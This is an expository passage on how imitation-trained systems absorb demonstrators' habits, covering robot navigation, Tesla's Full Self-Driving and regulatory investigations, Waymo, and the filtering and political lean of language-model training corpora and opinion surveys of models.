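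Moving a planner within Japan keeps the traffic law and driving side fixed. In *To Route or to Adapt?*, Li, Javanmardi and colleagues (2026) tested a planner with four modules, each specialised for a different site, at three new places in Aichi Prefecture. They measured how far each planned path deviated sideways from the direction of the starting lane. Choosing the best module for each scene in hindsight reduced the average deviation by only 0.9 metres.

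Further training on 20 scenes from one of the new places, mixed with scenes from the original sites, reduced the average much more, from 12.4 to 6.9 metres. The team computed the reward from maps and routes, so this training needed no new demonstrators. The worst results came from an open park without the paired opposing lanes found at every training site. These results are consistent with the layout of the new places being the cause of the problem.

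The measure has a serious weakness because a car that hardly moves also stays close to its lane. Li and colleagues found that two other adaptation methods got low scores by planning paths that were nearly stationary or ignored the scene. In a separate test on nuPlan, further training brought the planned paths closer to the lane but made the driving worse when the car acted on its plans in simulation.

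### What more varied data fixes

Recording demonstrations in more places is the obvious remedy for problems caused by unfamiliar places, and the added variety does improve skill. For *SocialNav* (2025), a navigation model for robots among pedestrians, adding many walking paths from internet videos raised the success rate by 11.7 points and two social compliance scores by 4.9 and 7.9 points. *Learning Social Navigation from Internet Videos in the Policy State Space* (2026) also found that more video helped.

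The results of that second project also depended heavily on how the video was used. A policy that imitated the person filming succeeded in 55.3% of tests, while one that learned by trial and error in a simulator, among replayed pedestrians from the video, succeeded in 91.4%. Both policies used the same kind of footage, but the more successful one got its goals from a written reward instead of from the person filming.

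Han and colleagues in Toronto changed the training method without collecting more data. Their full method raised the success rate from 28% to 98% in simulation, and from 38% to 79% over 24 runs with real pedestrians. These gains are larger than the losses from moving between Boston and Singapore, so comparing two systems from different cities is a poor measure of the city's effect unless both used the same training method.

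Han and colleagues also removed every clockwise path from the training data in a simulated version of the project. The plain imitator then did much worse on clockwise paths, but the full method, which includes the mirrored recordings, did almost as well as before. Mirroring can therefore make up for some missing variety. The robot was scored only on success, collisions and time, so losing a passing convention would not have lowered its scores unless it caused failures, collisions or delays.

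Variety has to be of the right kind. Xing and colleagues, whose robots picked up a Coke can when told to move a spoon, trace the problem to collections in which each laboratory contributes its own tasks, filmed in its own surroundings. They calculate how strongly the surroundings reveal the task when two laboratories have nothing in common:

association = 4 ÷ (C + 4)

C is the total variety of tasks and surroundings within the two laboratories, measured in bits. If each laboratory records one task from one camera position, C is 0 and the association is 1, meaning the camera position fully identifies the task. If each instead records four tasks from four camera positions, with every combination equally frequent, each laboratory has 2 bits of variety in tasks and 2 in camera positions, so C is 8 and the association falls to a third. However much each laboratory records, the association stays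 above zero as long as the two have no tasks or surroundings in common.

Filming different tasks from the same camera positions can remove the association between task and position, which is why adding a third task filmed from both positions worked so well on Xing and colleagues' real robot arm. Where new recordings are too expensive, engineers can generate the missing views. The researchers used an image generator to show each task from the other task's camera position, and success on unfamiliar combinations of task and position rose from 20% to 55%.

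### When the right action depends on the place

This fix assumes that the correct action depends only on the task, which isn't true of local norms. The analysis by Xing and colleagues treats the surroundings as irrelevant by definition. That is reasonable when the task is placing a spoon, which goes on the towel in any laboratory. But a robot choosing a side of a corridor needs to know whether it is in Michigan or Osaka, and the surroundings may be its only clue.

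Engineers could apply the same technique to ACME, the five-country pedestrian dataset, by generating Japanese backgrounds for the American recordings and American backgrounds for the Japanese ones. The robot would get better at ignoring irrelevant scenery, but it would also lose the connection between the scenery and the side people walk on, so the best-fitting policy would again average the two countries. Ten times as many recordings from the same sites would only make that average more precise.

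Zhu and colleagues handle conflicting local driving rules by giving their model a label for the region along with the camera image, speed and navigation command. They point out that a right turn on red may be normal in San Francisco but is banned in New York City, so training on both without the location leaves the model with "ambiguous samples". They trained their model on three public datasets covering 11 locations, and it outperformed ordinary imitation models by over 14% on recorded drives and 30% in simulation. Part of its network came to distinguish left-hand from right-hand traffic. The improvement can't be attributed to the label alone, because the model also had a new architecture and training objective.

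A region label only helps if the training data include enough drivers from that region, and somebody has to set the boundaries between regions. Zhu and colleagues tried both city labels and neighbourhoods that an algorithm had grouped. Even with the right label and plenty of local recordings, the developers would have to decide whether a car in Pittsburgh should make the Pittsburgh left, which is customary there but takes the right of way from oncoming drivers.

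## Self-driving systems observed on public roads

The Pittsburgh left is a local custom that conflicts with right-of-way rules. Custom and law conflict more commonly at stop signs, where drivers must stop but many roll through slowly. Tesla has handled stop signs in two ways in Full Self-Driving (Supervised), or FSD, a driver-assistance system that steers, accelerates and brakes while the driver watches the road and stays ready to take over. Early versions relied on a large body of hand-written driving code, and later ones imitate recorded drivers.

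### Rolling through stop signs

In October 2020, Tesla gave some Full Self-Driving users a feature called "rolling stop", which let the car pass through a junction with stop signs on every side at up to 5.6 mph. Tesla's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 22V-037* (2022) lists seven conditions for it, including that the driver had switched the feature on, every road into the junction had a speed limit of 30 mph or less, and the car had detected no relevant pedestrians or cyclists nearby. If any condition failed, the car stopped completely. Tesla knew of no crashes related to the feature, but after two meetings in January 2022 with the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration, the US vehicle-safety regulator, it recalled 53,822 cars to disable the feature with a software update.

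Tesla's engineers wrote the conditions for this behaviour, perhaps with human drivers in mind; the car did not copy it from recordings. Tesla could therefore explain the conditions to officials and remove the behaviour by turning off one function.

Version 12 of Tesla's Full Self-Driving (FSD) software had no rolling-stop function to turn off, because it had learned to drive from videos of human drivers. Tesla's chief executive, Elon Musk, demonstrated it in a livestream in August 2023 and said it contained no code for stopping at stop signs or slowing down for speed bumps. Kothari (2023) reports in *Key Takeaways From Tesla CEO Elon Musk’s FSD V12 Test Drive* that the car rolled over the painted line at one junction. Ashok Elluswamy, who led the software team, said that only 0.5% of people actually stop at stop signs. Musk said Tesla had trained the system to obey the signs because regulators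 insisted.

The 0.5% figure is ambiguous. Notebookcheck reports it as the share of drivers who come to a complete halt at all stop signs. That would exclude a driver who halts at nine signs out of ten, so full stops could still be common in Tesla's recordings. If Elluswamy meant that 0.5% of individual stops are complete, full stops would be very rare.

Suppose only 0.5% of recorded approaches to a stop sign end in a full stop. A car trained on these recordings by behaviour cloning would stop fully at about one sign in 200. To make it stop fully at 95% of signs, Tesla could count each full stop about 3,800 times as heavily as each rolling one, or discard nearly all the rolling stops. Either way, Tesla would be using a written law to choose which demonstrations the car copied.

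Drivers who rarely stop for a sign alone probably do stop when another car is crossing. A network trained on the remaining clips could therefore still learn to stop for the other car and roll through when the junction is empty, which would be an example of the causal confusion that de Haan and colleagues described. To prevent this, Tesla would need recordings of people stopping at empty junctions, which it could get by hiring drivers and telling them to stop.

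### Choosing which drivers to copy

Musk also said during the livestream that large amounts of mediocre data do not improve driving, so Tesla needed a way to pick good drivers. According to Teslarati's *Tesla FSD v12 shifts away from ‘rules-based’ approach*, which summarises a preview of Walter Isaacson's 2023 biography of Musk, the network had analysed 10 million clips of the best available drivers by early 2023. Workers in Buffalo, New York, reviewed the footage, and Musk told them to train the network on things "a five-star Uber driver would do".

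Passengers give Uber drivers their star ratings. They notice hard braking and wrong turns, but a passenger who is late for a flight may be happy with a driver who rolls through an empty junction or squeezes past a cyclist, and the cyclist can't rate the driver. Musk's standard therefore favours people inside the car over people outside it. It is unclear how much this affected the training, because Teslarati reports Musk's instruction but not which clips the workers kept.

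Isaacson's account also includes a good argument for imitation. Dhaval Shroff, a Tesla employee who compared the method to ChatGPT, helped show Musk a car driving around bins, debris and upturned traffic cones. A car that learns from people can cross a painted line to get past a fallen bin, while a car that never breaks that rule might stay stuck behind it. But a car that learns from people could also learn to creep past stop signs, which breaks a minor rule too. According to Isaacson, US safety officials were studying whether to let self-driving cars imitate such habits.

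Some drivers' routes reportedly got more attention than others. More than a dozen current and former Tesla workers, nearly all of them anonymous, spoke to Business Insider, whose report Electrek (2024) summarises. They said that colleagues scrutinised footage from Musk's own cars and gave "VIP" treatment to data from well-known YouTubers.

If Tesla also trained more heavily on this footage, the streets where these people drive would have more weight in the pooled data. The car would then be more likely to drive unusually well on those streets than to drive like Musk, since the workers described looking for mistakes to fix. The models that Poh and colleagues tested did unusually well on streets they had memorised. If the same happened with FSD, the YouTubers' videos would give too favourable an impression of how it drives elsewhere.

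The Information reports that drivers in the Sunset District, a residential part of San Francisco, often took control from FSD, which hesitated over left turns on two-way streets, some with public transport lanes between the two directions of traffic. According to a former employee, Tesla sent in dozens of test drivers and rapidly updated the software in their cars.

Using takeovers to decide what to work on is sensible, and it resembles DAgger in that the policy's own mistakes guide what engineers do next. But it gives impatient drivers more influence than patient ones, because drivers leave a record when they take over from a car that waits too long, but not when they are content to wait. Pedestrians who think the car should have waited longer cannot take over.

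### What Tesla's labelers described

In May 2026, Reuters published an investigation based partly on interviews with nine former Tesla data labelers and a former self-driving engineer. Labelers watch video from cars using FSD, mark good and bad driving, and pass problems on to engineers. Five former employees said the clips regularly showed speeding, and that engineers and others above the labelers treated it as a low priority.

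If Tesla worked on other problems first, its cars could copy speeding from human drivers without the company ever deciding to allow it. Those priorities may be defensible when the cars also fail to stop for school buses, but they leave the speeding uncorrected.

Copying probably does not explain all the speeding. Tesla deliberately introduced a mode for more aggressive driving, "Mad Max", and one employee said that labelers regularly saw cars exceed the limit by 20 to 30 mph afterward. Another labeler reported a car doing 60 mph in a 25 mph zone, which sounds more like a misread limit than a habit learned from good drivers.

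Four former Tesla employees said managers often launched projects in response to news reports or social media posts. One project followed a video in which light reflecting off a passenger's watch blinded a camera and shut FSD down. Another followed reports of cars failing to stop at railway crossings. If Tesla sets priorities this way, it is more likely to fix a dramatic failure than a small, constant discourtesy, such as stopping a little too close to people on a crosswalk.

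The former employees also described how Tesla prepared for its robotaxi service in Austin, Texas, which opened in June 2025. For months before the launch, the company filmed a limited zone of the city, and labelers annotated the video so the software could handle situations such as picking up passengers. The labeling staff in Utah doubled to about 300 in the six months before the launch and worked mainly on Austin. One former employee said the cars could not "get creative outside of that" zone. Musk had described FSD as a general solution that needed no detailed local maps. Nearly a year after the launch, Tesla had only about 50 robotaxis in the city.

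Austin is a poor place to test learned norms because the company prepared the software for the streets where the public would see it. Smooth driving there is weak evidence of how the cars would behave on streets that nobody had annotated.

Reuters did not see the clips, and Tesla did not respond to its detailed questions. Labelers see only the footage that managers assign to them, and the company has good reason to assign clips where something went wrong, so their accounts can't show how often FSD speeds. The accounts are better evidence of how the company treated speeding, since five people described it similarly. However, unhappy employees may be more willing to talk to reporters.

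### Launching in China

Tesla trains FSD on video from its own cars. In January 2025, Musk told investors that the Chinese government would not let Tesla move training video out of the country, and that the US government would not let it train in China (Hetzner, 2025, *Elon Musk’s dream of Tesla robotaxis has been stymied in China*). Tesla instead trained on videos of Chinese streets that it found on the internet.

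Driving videos posted online show how the streets look and how other vehicles move. They usually don't record what the driver did with the wheel and pedals, so engineers have to estimate it from the footage. The people who upload them also choose what to show, and an uneventful commute is less likely to attract viewers than a near miss.

Musk named bus lanes as one of the biggest challenges. Cars may use them only at certain hours, and a driver who enters at the wrong time gets an automatic fine. A clip of a car in a bus lane could therefore be a good demonstration if filmed at noon and a bad one if filmed at eight in the morning. Unless the network can infer the time and read the sign, it can't distinguish the two cases, and the best imitator will average them.

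Tesla released a limited version of its self-driving software in China on 25 February 2025. Automotive World reports that the car blogger Chen Zhen posted footage of a single drive that earned seven fines. The car had driven in bicycle lanes, crossed solid lines and gone straight from turning lanes. The state-owned outlet Shine compared Tesla's system with two Chinese ones. In one session, the Tesla committed 34 traffic violations and its driver had to intervene 24 times. A Li Auto L7 and an Aito M9 each committed 14 violations, and their drivers had to intervene nine and 12 times.

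These reports establish that the software broke Chinese traffic rules, sometimes many times in one drive, but not that it learned to do so from American drivers. Its use of bicycle lanes is the most plausible example of a learned American habit, because drivers in California are supposed to move into the bicycle lane before turning right, so a manoeuvre that earns a fine in China could be correct there. But a car that failed to recognise the lane would make the same mistake. Driving straight on from a turning lane is illegal in both countries, so the demonstrators' norms are an unlikely explanation for that violation.

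The Chinese systems did better, which fits the idea that local recordings help, but they also had different sensors and software, and they still committed 14 violations each. One session per car is a small sample, and a state-owned outlet may have welcomed the result. A more useful test would compare the same Tesla software before and after training on Chinese drivers, on the same route at the same hour.

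### Red lights and oncoming lanes

In October 2025, NHTSA opened an investigation into traffic violations by cars using FSD, covering about 2.88 million vehicles. NHTSA's *ODI Resume* (2025) counts 58 incidents, including 14 crashes that injured 23 people and killed nobody. In most of the reports, cars ran red lights or entered oncoming lanes.

Details of the red-light incidents suggest causes other than imitation of people who run red lights. In some incidents, the car apparently stopped completely and then drove into the junction while the light was still red. A driver who ignores red lights would be unlikely to stop first. The car may have responded to a signal meant for another lane, or to vehicles beside it starting to move. Several incidents also happened at the same junction in Joppa, Maryland, which suggests that something about that junction contributed. NHTSA understands that Tesla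 has since acted to address the problem there.

The investigation includes cars that drove straight through a junction from a turn-only lane. Fortune (2023) reports that regulators had listed the same behaviour when they pressed Tesla into recalling nearly 363,000 cars in February 2023, six months before Musk demonstrated version 12. The software in those cars still contained the hand-written driving code. Because the violation can occur with or without that code, observing the violation does not reveal its cause.

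Complaints had risen from 44 to 62 by December 2025, when NHTSA's *Information Request ID PE25012-01* (2025) asked Tesla for its records of such incidents, the software version in each car and the warnings each driver received. The investigation was still active in May 2026, when Reuters counted four NHTSA investigations of FSD and Autopilot, Tesla's older system. Another of the four, which NHTSA has since upgraded to an engineering analysis, concerns crashes in fog, sun glare and other conditions that reduce visibility. It is about whether the cars can see, so it has little bearing on what they copied.

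### Keeping up with traffic in Europe

Tesla has asked European regulators to let FSD drive, in certain cases, at a speed suited to the surrounding traffic, even above the speed limit the car has detected. This is the last of five requests in *Article 39*, Tesla's case for exemptions from the rules on driver-assistance systems. *Article 39* says that FSD's central neural network learns to imitate "high quality and safe driving from humans", and argues that such a system doesn't fit regulations that prescribe fixed rules.

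Tesla supports this request with an analysis it calls Study 8. It randomly selected 708 moments from its engineering fleet's drives in Europe. In each, the car was already driving faster than the detected speed limit, a function called "vision max speed" had raised its maximum speed above that limit, and at least one other vehicle was travelling in the same direction ahead of or behind it. Tesla then excluded moments when the car or the surrounding traffic was moving slower than 25 km/h, which left 680.

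The Tesla was above the detected speed limit in all 680 samples. In 668 of them (98%), it drove no faster than the median speed of the vehicles around it, so the median speed was also above the limit. In the other 12, it drove slightly faster than the median but no faster than the fastest vehicle. In this study, when FSD exceeded the detected limit, other drivers nearly always did too.

Tesla gives a safety reason for allowing this. A car that detects the wrong limit and obeys it may drive much more slowly than everyone else. For example, a car on a motorway would be dangerous if it read a 50 km/h sign on a side road and braked to 50. The speed of other traffic is good evidence of such a mistake.

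But the requested exemption would also cover a car that has read the limit correctly among drivers who are ignoring it. Study 8 compares the car's speed with that of other vehicles but not with the legal limit, so it cannot show how many of the 680 moments involved a wrong reading and how many involved other drivers speeding. Somebody could check this by looking up the legal limit for each location. The difference matters because the exemption would correct a fault if the car had misread the limit, but would make the car adopt a local habit if other drivers were speeding.

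The comparison with other vehicles is also easy to pass. A sample needs only one other vehicle to qualify, and that vehicle may be behind the Tesla. A driver following at a steady distance is going the same speed as the Tesla, so their matching speeds are no evidence that the Tesla matched its speed to the traffic. Because Tesla selected only moments when the car exceeded the detected limit, the study cannot show how often the car exceeds it.

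Speed also affects people outside the traffic. The samples include city streets, where a car doing 45 km/h in a 30 km/h zone may match the cars around it and still be too fast for the safety of a child crossing the road. Matching traffic could also perpetuate speeding. If most cars on a road used this rule, each would take its speed from the others, and the rule itself would never bring them back to the limit.

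In October 2026, NHTSA opened a review to decide whether to grant a petition alleging that Tesla's robotaxis exceed the posted limit in active school zones (*ODI Resume*, 2026). The petitioner supplied links to three videos. Even if the allegation is correct, the cause is unclear, because the cars might have missed the signs, followed other traffic or learned from drivers who don't slow down.

Tesla's wider safety case for Europe includes tests on fixed routes in Amsterdam, Barcelona, Copenhagen, Munich, Paris and Rome. A trained safety driver sat in the car, and a test counted as a failure if the driver had to step in to keep the car safe or stop it from breaking the law. Failures were rare overall but more common in some situations than in others.

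| Situation | Tests | Safety driver stepped in |
|---|---|---|
| Yielding to a tram | 1,181 | 0% |
| Yielding at a bicycle lane | 7,108 | 0.1% |
| Crosswalk | 47,474 | 0.3% |
| Roundabout | 6,974 | 1.1% |
| Traffic light | 34,024 | 2.5% |
| Stop sign | 2,707 | 7.1% |
| Staying out of a bus lane | 1,329 | 7.1% |

Stop signs and bus lanes had the highest failure rates of the situations tested. Tesla's demonstrators reportedly rolled through stop signs, and the company expected trouble with bus lanes in China. Imitation would produce this pattern if the human drivers in the training data often broke these two rules, but so would difficulty reading signs and lane markings. The test cars also drove the same routes many times, including 184 runs in Barcelona, so a few awkward junctions could account for many of the failures.

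Some of the drivers in Tesla's European training data are trained operators rather than ordinary owners. In what Tesla calls "Golden Manual" collection, these operators have driven nearly 2 million miles in Europe to record high-quality demonstrations. Germany accounts for 10% of the distance, the United Kingdom (where cars keep left) for 9%, and Finland for 2%. Tesla could have the operators make full stops at empty junctions, and could set the norm for speed by telling them either to obey the limit or to keep up with traffic. The published figures do not include the instructions the operators received.

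Tesla also argues that FSD is safer than manual driving. It calculates that in North America, cars using FSD had 40% to 69% fewer major collisions per mile than manually driven Teslas with active safety features, depending on the type of road. This comparison is better than those behind some of the company's public claims. Reuters found that Tesla based its claim that FSD was ten times safer than human drivers on a comparison of Tesla crashes that triggered airbags with all crashes in which a vehicle needed towing. Counting only airbag crashes for both groups reduced the advantage to about threefold. Tesla also compared its cars, which were about four years old on average, with a national fleet averaging nearly 13. Koopman objects in *New Tesla FSD safety data* that comparing a new car with an old one is irrelevant to whether turning FSD on improves safety.

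Comparing Teslas using FSD with Teslas driven manually removes much of that problem, but drivers still choose when to turn FSD on. Tesla acknowledges that its figures are not causal estimates and don't control for weather, traffic density, time of day or the difficulty of the situation. The figures also don't isolate the effect of speed. FSD could be safer than manual driving overall because it never gets distracted, and would be even safer if it kept to the speed limit.

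### Waymo's maps and driving style

Waymo, a robotaxi company owned by Alphabet, relies more openly on local preparation. According to Reuters, it maps each city extensively before launching there, and its driverless cars now operate in 11 US metropolitan areas. A good map can store the hours of a bus lane, so the car doesn't have to infer them from other drivers. Maps help less with courtesies, such as how long to wait for a pedestrian hesitating at the kerb. Musk has called Waymo's localised approach "quite fragile", though the work that labelers described in Austin resembles it on a smaller scale.

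In 2025, news reports described Waymo's cars as driving more assertively than before. New training data or deliberate tuning could cause such a change, and a passenger would feel the same difference either way. If the company had added recordings from busier streets, where drivers leave smaller gaps, its cars might have become bolder without anyone intending it. Engineers could also have reduced the planning software's penalty for making another driver slow down.

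Data and tuning are also hard to separate in principle, because engineers who want a bolder car can train it on bolder drivers. Whether the choice was silent depends on whether anyone at the company chose assertiveness as a goal. Tesla clearly did for its Mad Max mode, which it offers to drivers as a more aggressive option, even if every manoeuvre in it comes from human clips. For Waymo, the most informative evidence would be internal records of what changed in each software release. The company could also replay the same traffic scenes with the old and new software, then retrain the new software without the new recordings and repeat the test.

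Waymo's published safety research is more careful than Tesla's, though it does not address this question. Reuters reports that the company compares its cars with human drivers in the same markets, adjusts for the types of road and neighbourhood, and works with outside researchers to publish the results in peer-reviewed journals. This gives it a reasonable comparison group for crashes. Driving style needs a different measure, because two cars can have the same crash rate even if one drives timidly and the other assertively around pedestrians.

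### Missing comparisons

Nobody outside Tesla has the clips it trained on or the instructions it gave the people who selected them. Redactions in federal records also limit what the public can learn about deaths in cars reportedly using Autopilot or FSD, according to *Tesla Autopilot or FSD engaged in three more fatal crashes* (Hill and Parkinson, 2026).

Publicly reported incidents are a selective sample. Owners complain to NHTSA when a car runs a red light but don't report the lights it obeys, and bloggers have more reason to post about getting seven fines than about getting none. In a December 2025 letter, NHTSA asked Tesla how many miles its cars drove each month with FSD engaged. The agency could use that figure and a complete list of violations to calculate a violation rate. It would still need the rate for human drivers on similar roads to know whether the software had copied their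 habits, improved on them or introduced new errors. In the letter's first nine questions, NHTSA asked about crashes, warnings and software changes, but did not ask directly whose driving Tesla used for training.

These observations also lack a control group. To find out whether FSD rolls through stop signs because its demonstrators did, someone would have to train the same network with and without rolling stops in the training data, then test both versions at the same junctions. Tesla could run this experiment in simulation with data it already has, but outsiders can only measure how fast the cars cross the stop line.

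## Surveys of training text and of language models' opinions

The text used to train some language models is public, unlike Tesla's driving clips. Researchers have examined this text to find out whose writing it contains. They have also asked the models opinion-poll questions and compared the answers with those of real populations. If a corpus and a model show the same slant, the model may have copied it from the writers, but there are other possible explanations.

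### Whose writing survives the filters

Most language model developers start with an archive of web pages that Common Crawl, a small Californian nonprofit, has collected since 2008. Common Crawl estimates that its archive supplies 70–90% of the training tokens for nearly all large language models. The nonprofit would benefit from a high estimate, but *Web Crawler Restrictions, AI Training Datasets* (2025) also describes the archive as central to most AI training.

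Common Crawl's archive is much smaller than the web. For *A Critical Analysis of the Largest Source for Generative AI Training Data*, Baack (2024) interviewed Common Crawl's director and main crawl engineer, who rejected the popular idea that the archive is a copy of the internet. The crawler fetches about three billion pages a month, about half of which have appeared in earlier crawls. It chooses pages mainly by their website's *harmonic centrality*, a score for how closely other sites link to it. Each site that links to it directly adds 1 to the score, each site two links away adds 1/2, each site three links away adds 1/3, and so on. The crawler therefore takes more pages from a national newspaper that thousands of sites link to directly than from a village history society that only three link to, because the newspaper scores higher.

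Writers on rarely linked sites are the most likely to be missing. Facebook blocks the crawler, so its posts are missing too. A growing number of publishers, including the New York Times, now also block it to keep their work out of AI training. English dominates what remains, partly because the crawler runs on American servers and multilingual sites tend to send it their English version.

Developers then filter the archive. Google built C4, a widely used corpus, from the April 2019 crawl. *Documenting Large Webtext Corpora* (Dodge, Sap and colleagues, 2021) compares the text the filters kept with the text they removed. The crawl's English pages held 1.4 trillion tokens, of which C4 kept 156 billion. One rule deleted every line that did not end in a punctuation mark, which would remove much of a poem or a recipe's ingredient list.

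Google Patents contributes more text to C4 than any other website. It includes machine translations of foreign patents, so some of C4's demonstrators are translation programs. For every 10,000 pages on American servers, C4 has about 340 on servers in India and three on servers in Nigeria, although both countries have tens of millions of English speakers. Some Indian and Nigerian writers use servers abroad, so their real share of C4 is probably higher.

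To build an English corpus, developers run a program that estimates how likely each page is to be in English, and they discard pages below a cutoff, which was 99% for C4. *AboutMe* (Lucy, Gururangan and colleagues, 2024) tested four such programs and six quality filters on 10.3 million websites whose creators describe themselves on an "about" page. One language detector, CLD2, was 2.4 times as likely to remove pages from Eastern Asia as pages from Northern Europe. Some of the removed pages were in English but full of local names. Others included both English text and a translation, so filtering could remove the English text too.

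Pages from Asia scored lowest on all four language detectors, even after Lucy and colleagues controlled for topic and length. The sample contained only pages that one of the detectors had already rated as probably English, so the full loss may be larger. A country's wealth made no significant difference to its pages' scores.

Deduplication, which Lucy and colleagues did not test, removes repeated copies of pages or passages. If 500 newspapers reprint the same agency story and the developers keep one copy, the story's author is still in the corpus but counts once instead of 500 times. Deduplication therefore reduces the influence of whatever people copy most, including prayers, legal notices and spam.

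C4's developers removed every page that contained any word from a blocklist originally compiled to keep rude words out of a search engine's suggestions. This removed about 8% of the pages (30 million of 395 million) but 21% of the tokens. The removed pages averaged about 1,400 tokens and the remaining ones about 430, probably because a long page has more chances to contain a listed word. When Dodge and colleagues grouped a sample of the removed pages by topic, only 31% fell into groups that were mainly about sex. Other groups covered medicine, law and politics. The blocklist was especially likely to remove pages that mentioned a sexual orientation, including discussions of same-sex marriage.

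The blocklist also removed 42% of pages in African American English and 32% of those in Hispanic-aligned English, compared with 6.2% of those in White-aligned English. A model trained on tweets to recognise dialects assigned these labels, which describe a page's language rather than its author. After filtering, only 0.07% of C4's pages were in African American English. Without the blocklist, the share would have been about 0.11%, so most of the shortage has another cause. The crawl may have missed people who write in this dialect, or they may write differently on websites than on Twitter.

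### What counts as quality

A quality filter is a rule or classifier that determines which documents stay in the corpus. OpenAI used a classifier to filter the training text for GPT-3, its 2020 language model. The classifier learned to distinguish a random sample of Common Crawl from a reference collection of Wikipedia articles, books and web pages that Reddit users had linked to. It then scored other pages by how closely their words resembled those in the reference collection.

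A linked page entered the collection only if the Reddit post got at least three upvotes, so Reddit users helped choose the demonstrators. In 2016, 71% of Reddit's users were male and 59% were aged 18 to 29, according to figures cited in *Whose Language Counts as High Quality?* (Gururangan, Card and colleagues, 2022).

Gururangan and colleagues rebuilt the classifier and applied it to 910,000 articles from 1,410 American high-school newspapers. Among opinion pieces, those about Donald Trump and the presidential election scored 35 percentage points higher than those about food. Using "I" or "you" lowered the score by 5 points.

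Articles from schools in richer, more educated and more urban areas scored higher, but each effect was modest. Scores were 1 point higher where home values were twice as high, or where the share of adults with degrees was 17 percentage points higher. Together, all the factors explained 14% of the variation between schools. OpenAI sampled pages according to their scores, so a low-scoring page still had some chance of being kept. Under a strict cutoff, a difference of a point or two can decide whether a page near the cutoff is kept.

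The scores also had little to do with what readers might mean by quality. Articles from reliable and unreliable news sources scored about the same. Pulitzer-winning poems and plays scored lower than fan fiction.

Lucy and colleagues found that the reference collection used to train a classifier strongly affects which writers' pages it removes. They tested a classifier trained on pages linked from Reddit, like the filter for the Pile, a popular corpus. Keeping only the highest-scoring tenth of all pages would keep 43% of game developers' pages, while removing only the lowest-scoring tenth would remove 31% of home inspectors' pages. A classifier trained on Wikipedia instead gave high scores to sopranos and composers, and low scores to wedding planners and people who described themselves as "mama". A language model trained on the remaining pages might know a lot about opera and little about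 home inspection. Lucy and colleagues did not test whether it would also share opera singers' values.

Lucy and colleagues found that nearly all the filters removed organisations' pages more often than individuals', even on the same topic. They had expected the filters to favour organisations, which can pay for editors. Organisations' pages tended to be shorter and more repetitive.

Finally, developers decide how much weight to give each source. Baack reports that more than 80% of GPT-3's tokens came from Common Crawl, while Dodge and colleagues put its share of the training data at 60%. The figures probably differ because OpenAI sampled its smaller sources more heavily for their size during training. If so, a token from those sources counted, on average, at least two and a half times as much as one from Common Crawl. In the formula for pooled demonstrations, this sampling raises the weight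 wₖ of books, Wikipedia and pages that Reddit users liked.

### Politics in newer open corpora

Baack notes that leading AI companies increasingly keep their training data secret. But the nonprofit Allen Institute for AI published the pretraining, midtraining and post-training data for OLMo 3, its 2025 model. Midtraining comes between the other two stages and uses a smaller, more heavily filtered selection of data.

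In *What Is The Political Content in LLMs' Pre- and Post-Training Data?*, Ceron, Nikolaev and colleagues (2025) sampled these datasets and two older ones. They used language models to label each English document as left-leaning, right-leaning or neutral.

| Dataset | Use | Left-leaning | Right-leaning | Left-to-right ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dolma 3 | OLMo 3 pretraining | 3.84% | 2.17% | 1.8 |
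| Dolmino 3 | OLMo 3 midtraining | 3.06% | 1.85% | 1.7 |
| RefinedWeb | Falcon 2 pretraining | 3.13% | 1.38% | 2.3 |
| The Pile | Pythia pretraining | 4.46% | 1.75% | 2.6 |
| Example conversations | OLMo 3 post-training | 2.27% | 0.36% | 6.3 |
| Preferred and rejected answers | OLMo 3 post-training | 1.88% | 0.42% | 4.5 |

The labelling system recognised 59% of left-leaning articles and 75% of right-leaning ones in tests on news articles, so the true ratios of left-leaning to right-leaning text may be higher. A separate count, which classified news articles by the known leanings of their outlets, also found more left-leaning text in the three web corpora it covered. But the large majority of the documents are neutral, and Ceron and colleagues' analysis suggests that most of those are not about politics.

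The corpora leaned the same way on each of the eight policy issues that Ceron and colleagues examined, such as migration and social welfare. Differences in filtering seem to have affected only how strongly they leaned. On free-market economic policy, for example, the Pile and RefinedWeb leaned about twice as strongly as the OLMo 3 data. A developer who wanted a corpus with a different political leaning would probably need different sources as well as a different filter.

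The post-training data contain less politics but are more lopsided. They are also easier to change because they are much smaller. The example conversations take up 3 gigabytes, compared with about 4 terabytes for Dolma 3.

Publishing a corpus does not reveal who wrote it, because most web pages say little about who wrote them and the method of Lucy and colleagues works only for people who describe themselves. It does let readers check whether models share sources. OLMo 3 has seven datasets in common with SmolLM3, another open model, so a user who switches between them for a fresh perspective may get a model trained on many of the same writers.

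### Opinion polls for language models

Researchers measure whose opinions a model expresses by giving it multiple-choice questions from surveys of people. *Whose Opinions Do Language Models Reflect?* (Santurkar, Durmus and colleagues, 2023) used 1,498 questions that the Pew Research Center had asked Americans. It compared the probability that each model gave to each answer with the percentage of people who chose it.

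Their similarity score accounts for the order of the answers, so "a great deal" is closer to "a fair amount" than to "not at all". Suppose the public answers a four-option question as in the first row of this invented example.

| Respondent | A great deal | A fair amount | Not much | Not at all | Similarity to the public |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Public | 40% | 30% | 20% | 10% | 1 |
| Model that always gives the most common answer | 100% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0.67 |
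| Model that answers at random | 25% | 25% | 25% | 25% | 0.83 |
| Model with the opposite lean | 10% | 20% | 30% | 40% | 0.67 |

To turn the second row into the first, 30% of the answers have to move one step, 20% two steps and 10% three. The average move is therefore 0.3 + 0.4 + 0.3 = 1 step. The largest possible distance is three steps, so the similarity is 1 − 1/3 = 0.67. The researchers do this for every question and average the similarities.

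The model that answers at random scores highest of the three, although it has no opinions. The one that always agrees with the largest group scores no better than the one that leans the opposite way. A high score can therefore mean that a model spreads its answers widely, whichever way it leans. This may be why ada, a small early model from OpenAI, was closer to every political group, from very conservative to very liberal, than any of the other eight models that Santurkar and colleagues tested.

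The scores are more useful for comparing groups. All 60 demographic groups in the survey were closer in opinion to the American public as a whole than any of the nine models. All nine models poorly represented people over 65, widowed people and frequent churchgoers. The models' political lean also varied by topic, and even models that were liberal overall expressed conservative views on religion.

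Durmus, Nguyen and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Measuring the Representation of Subjective Global Opinions in Language Models*, extended the method to other countries. They combined 2,203 questions from Pew's international surveys with 353 from the World Values Survey. The latest round of the World Values Survey covers 66 countries and regions, with more than 1,000 respondents in each, according to *On the Alignment of Large Language Models with Global Human Opinion* (2025). Using a similarity measure that ignores the order of the answers, Durmus and colleagues found that an Anthropic model's answers were closest to those of people in the United States, Canada, Australia, and some European and South American countries.

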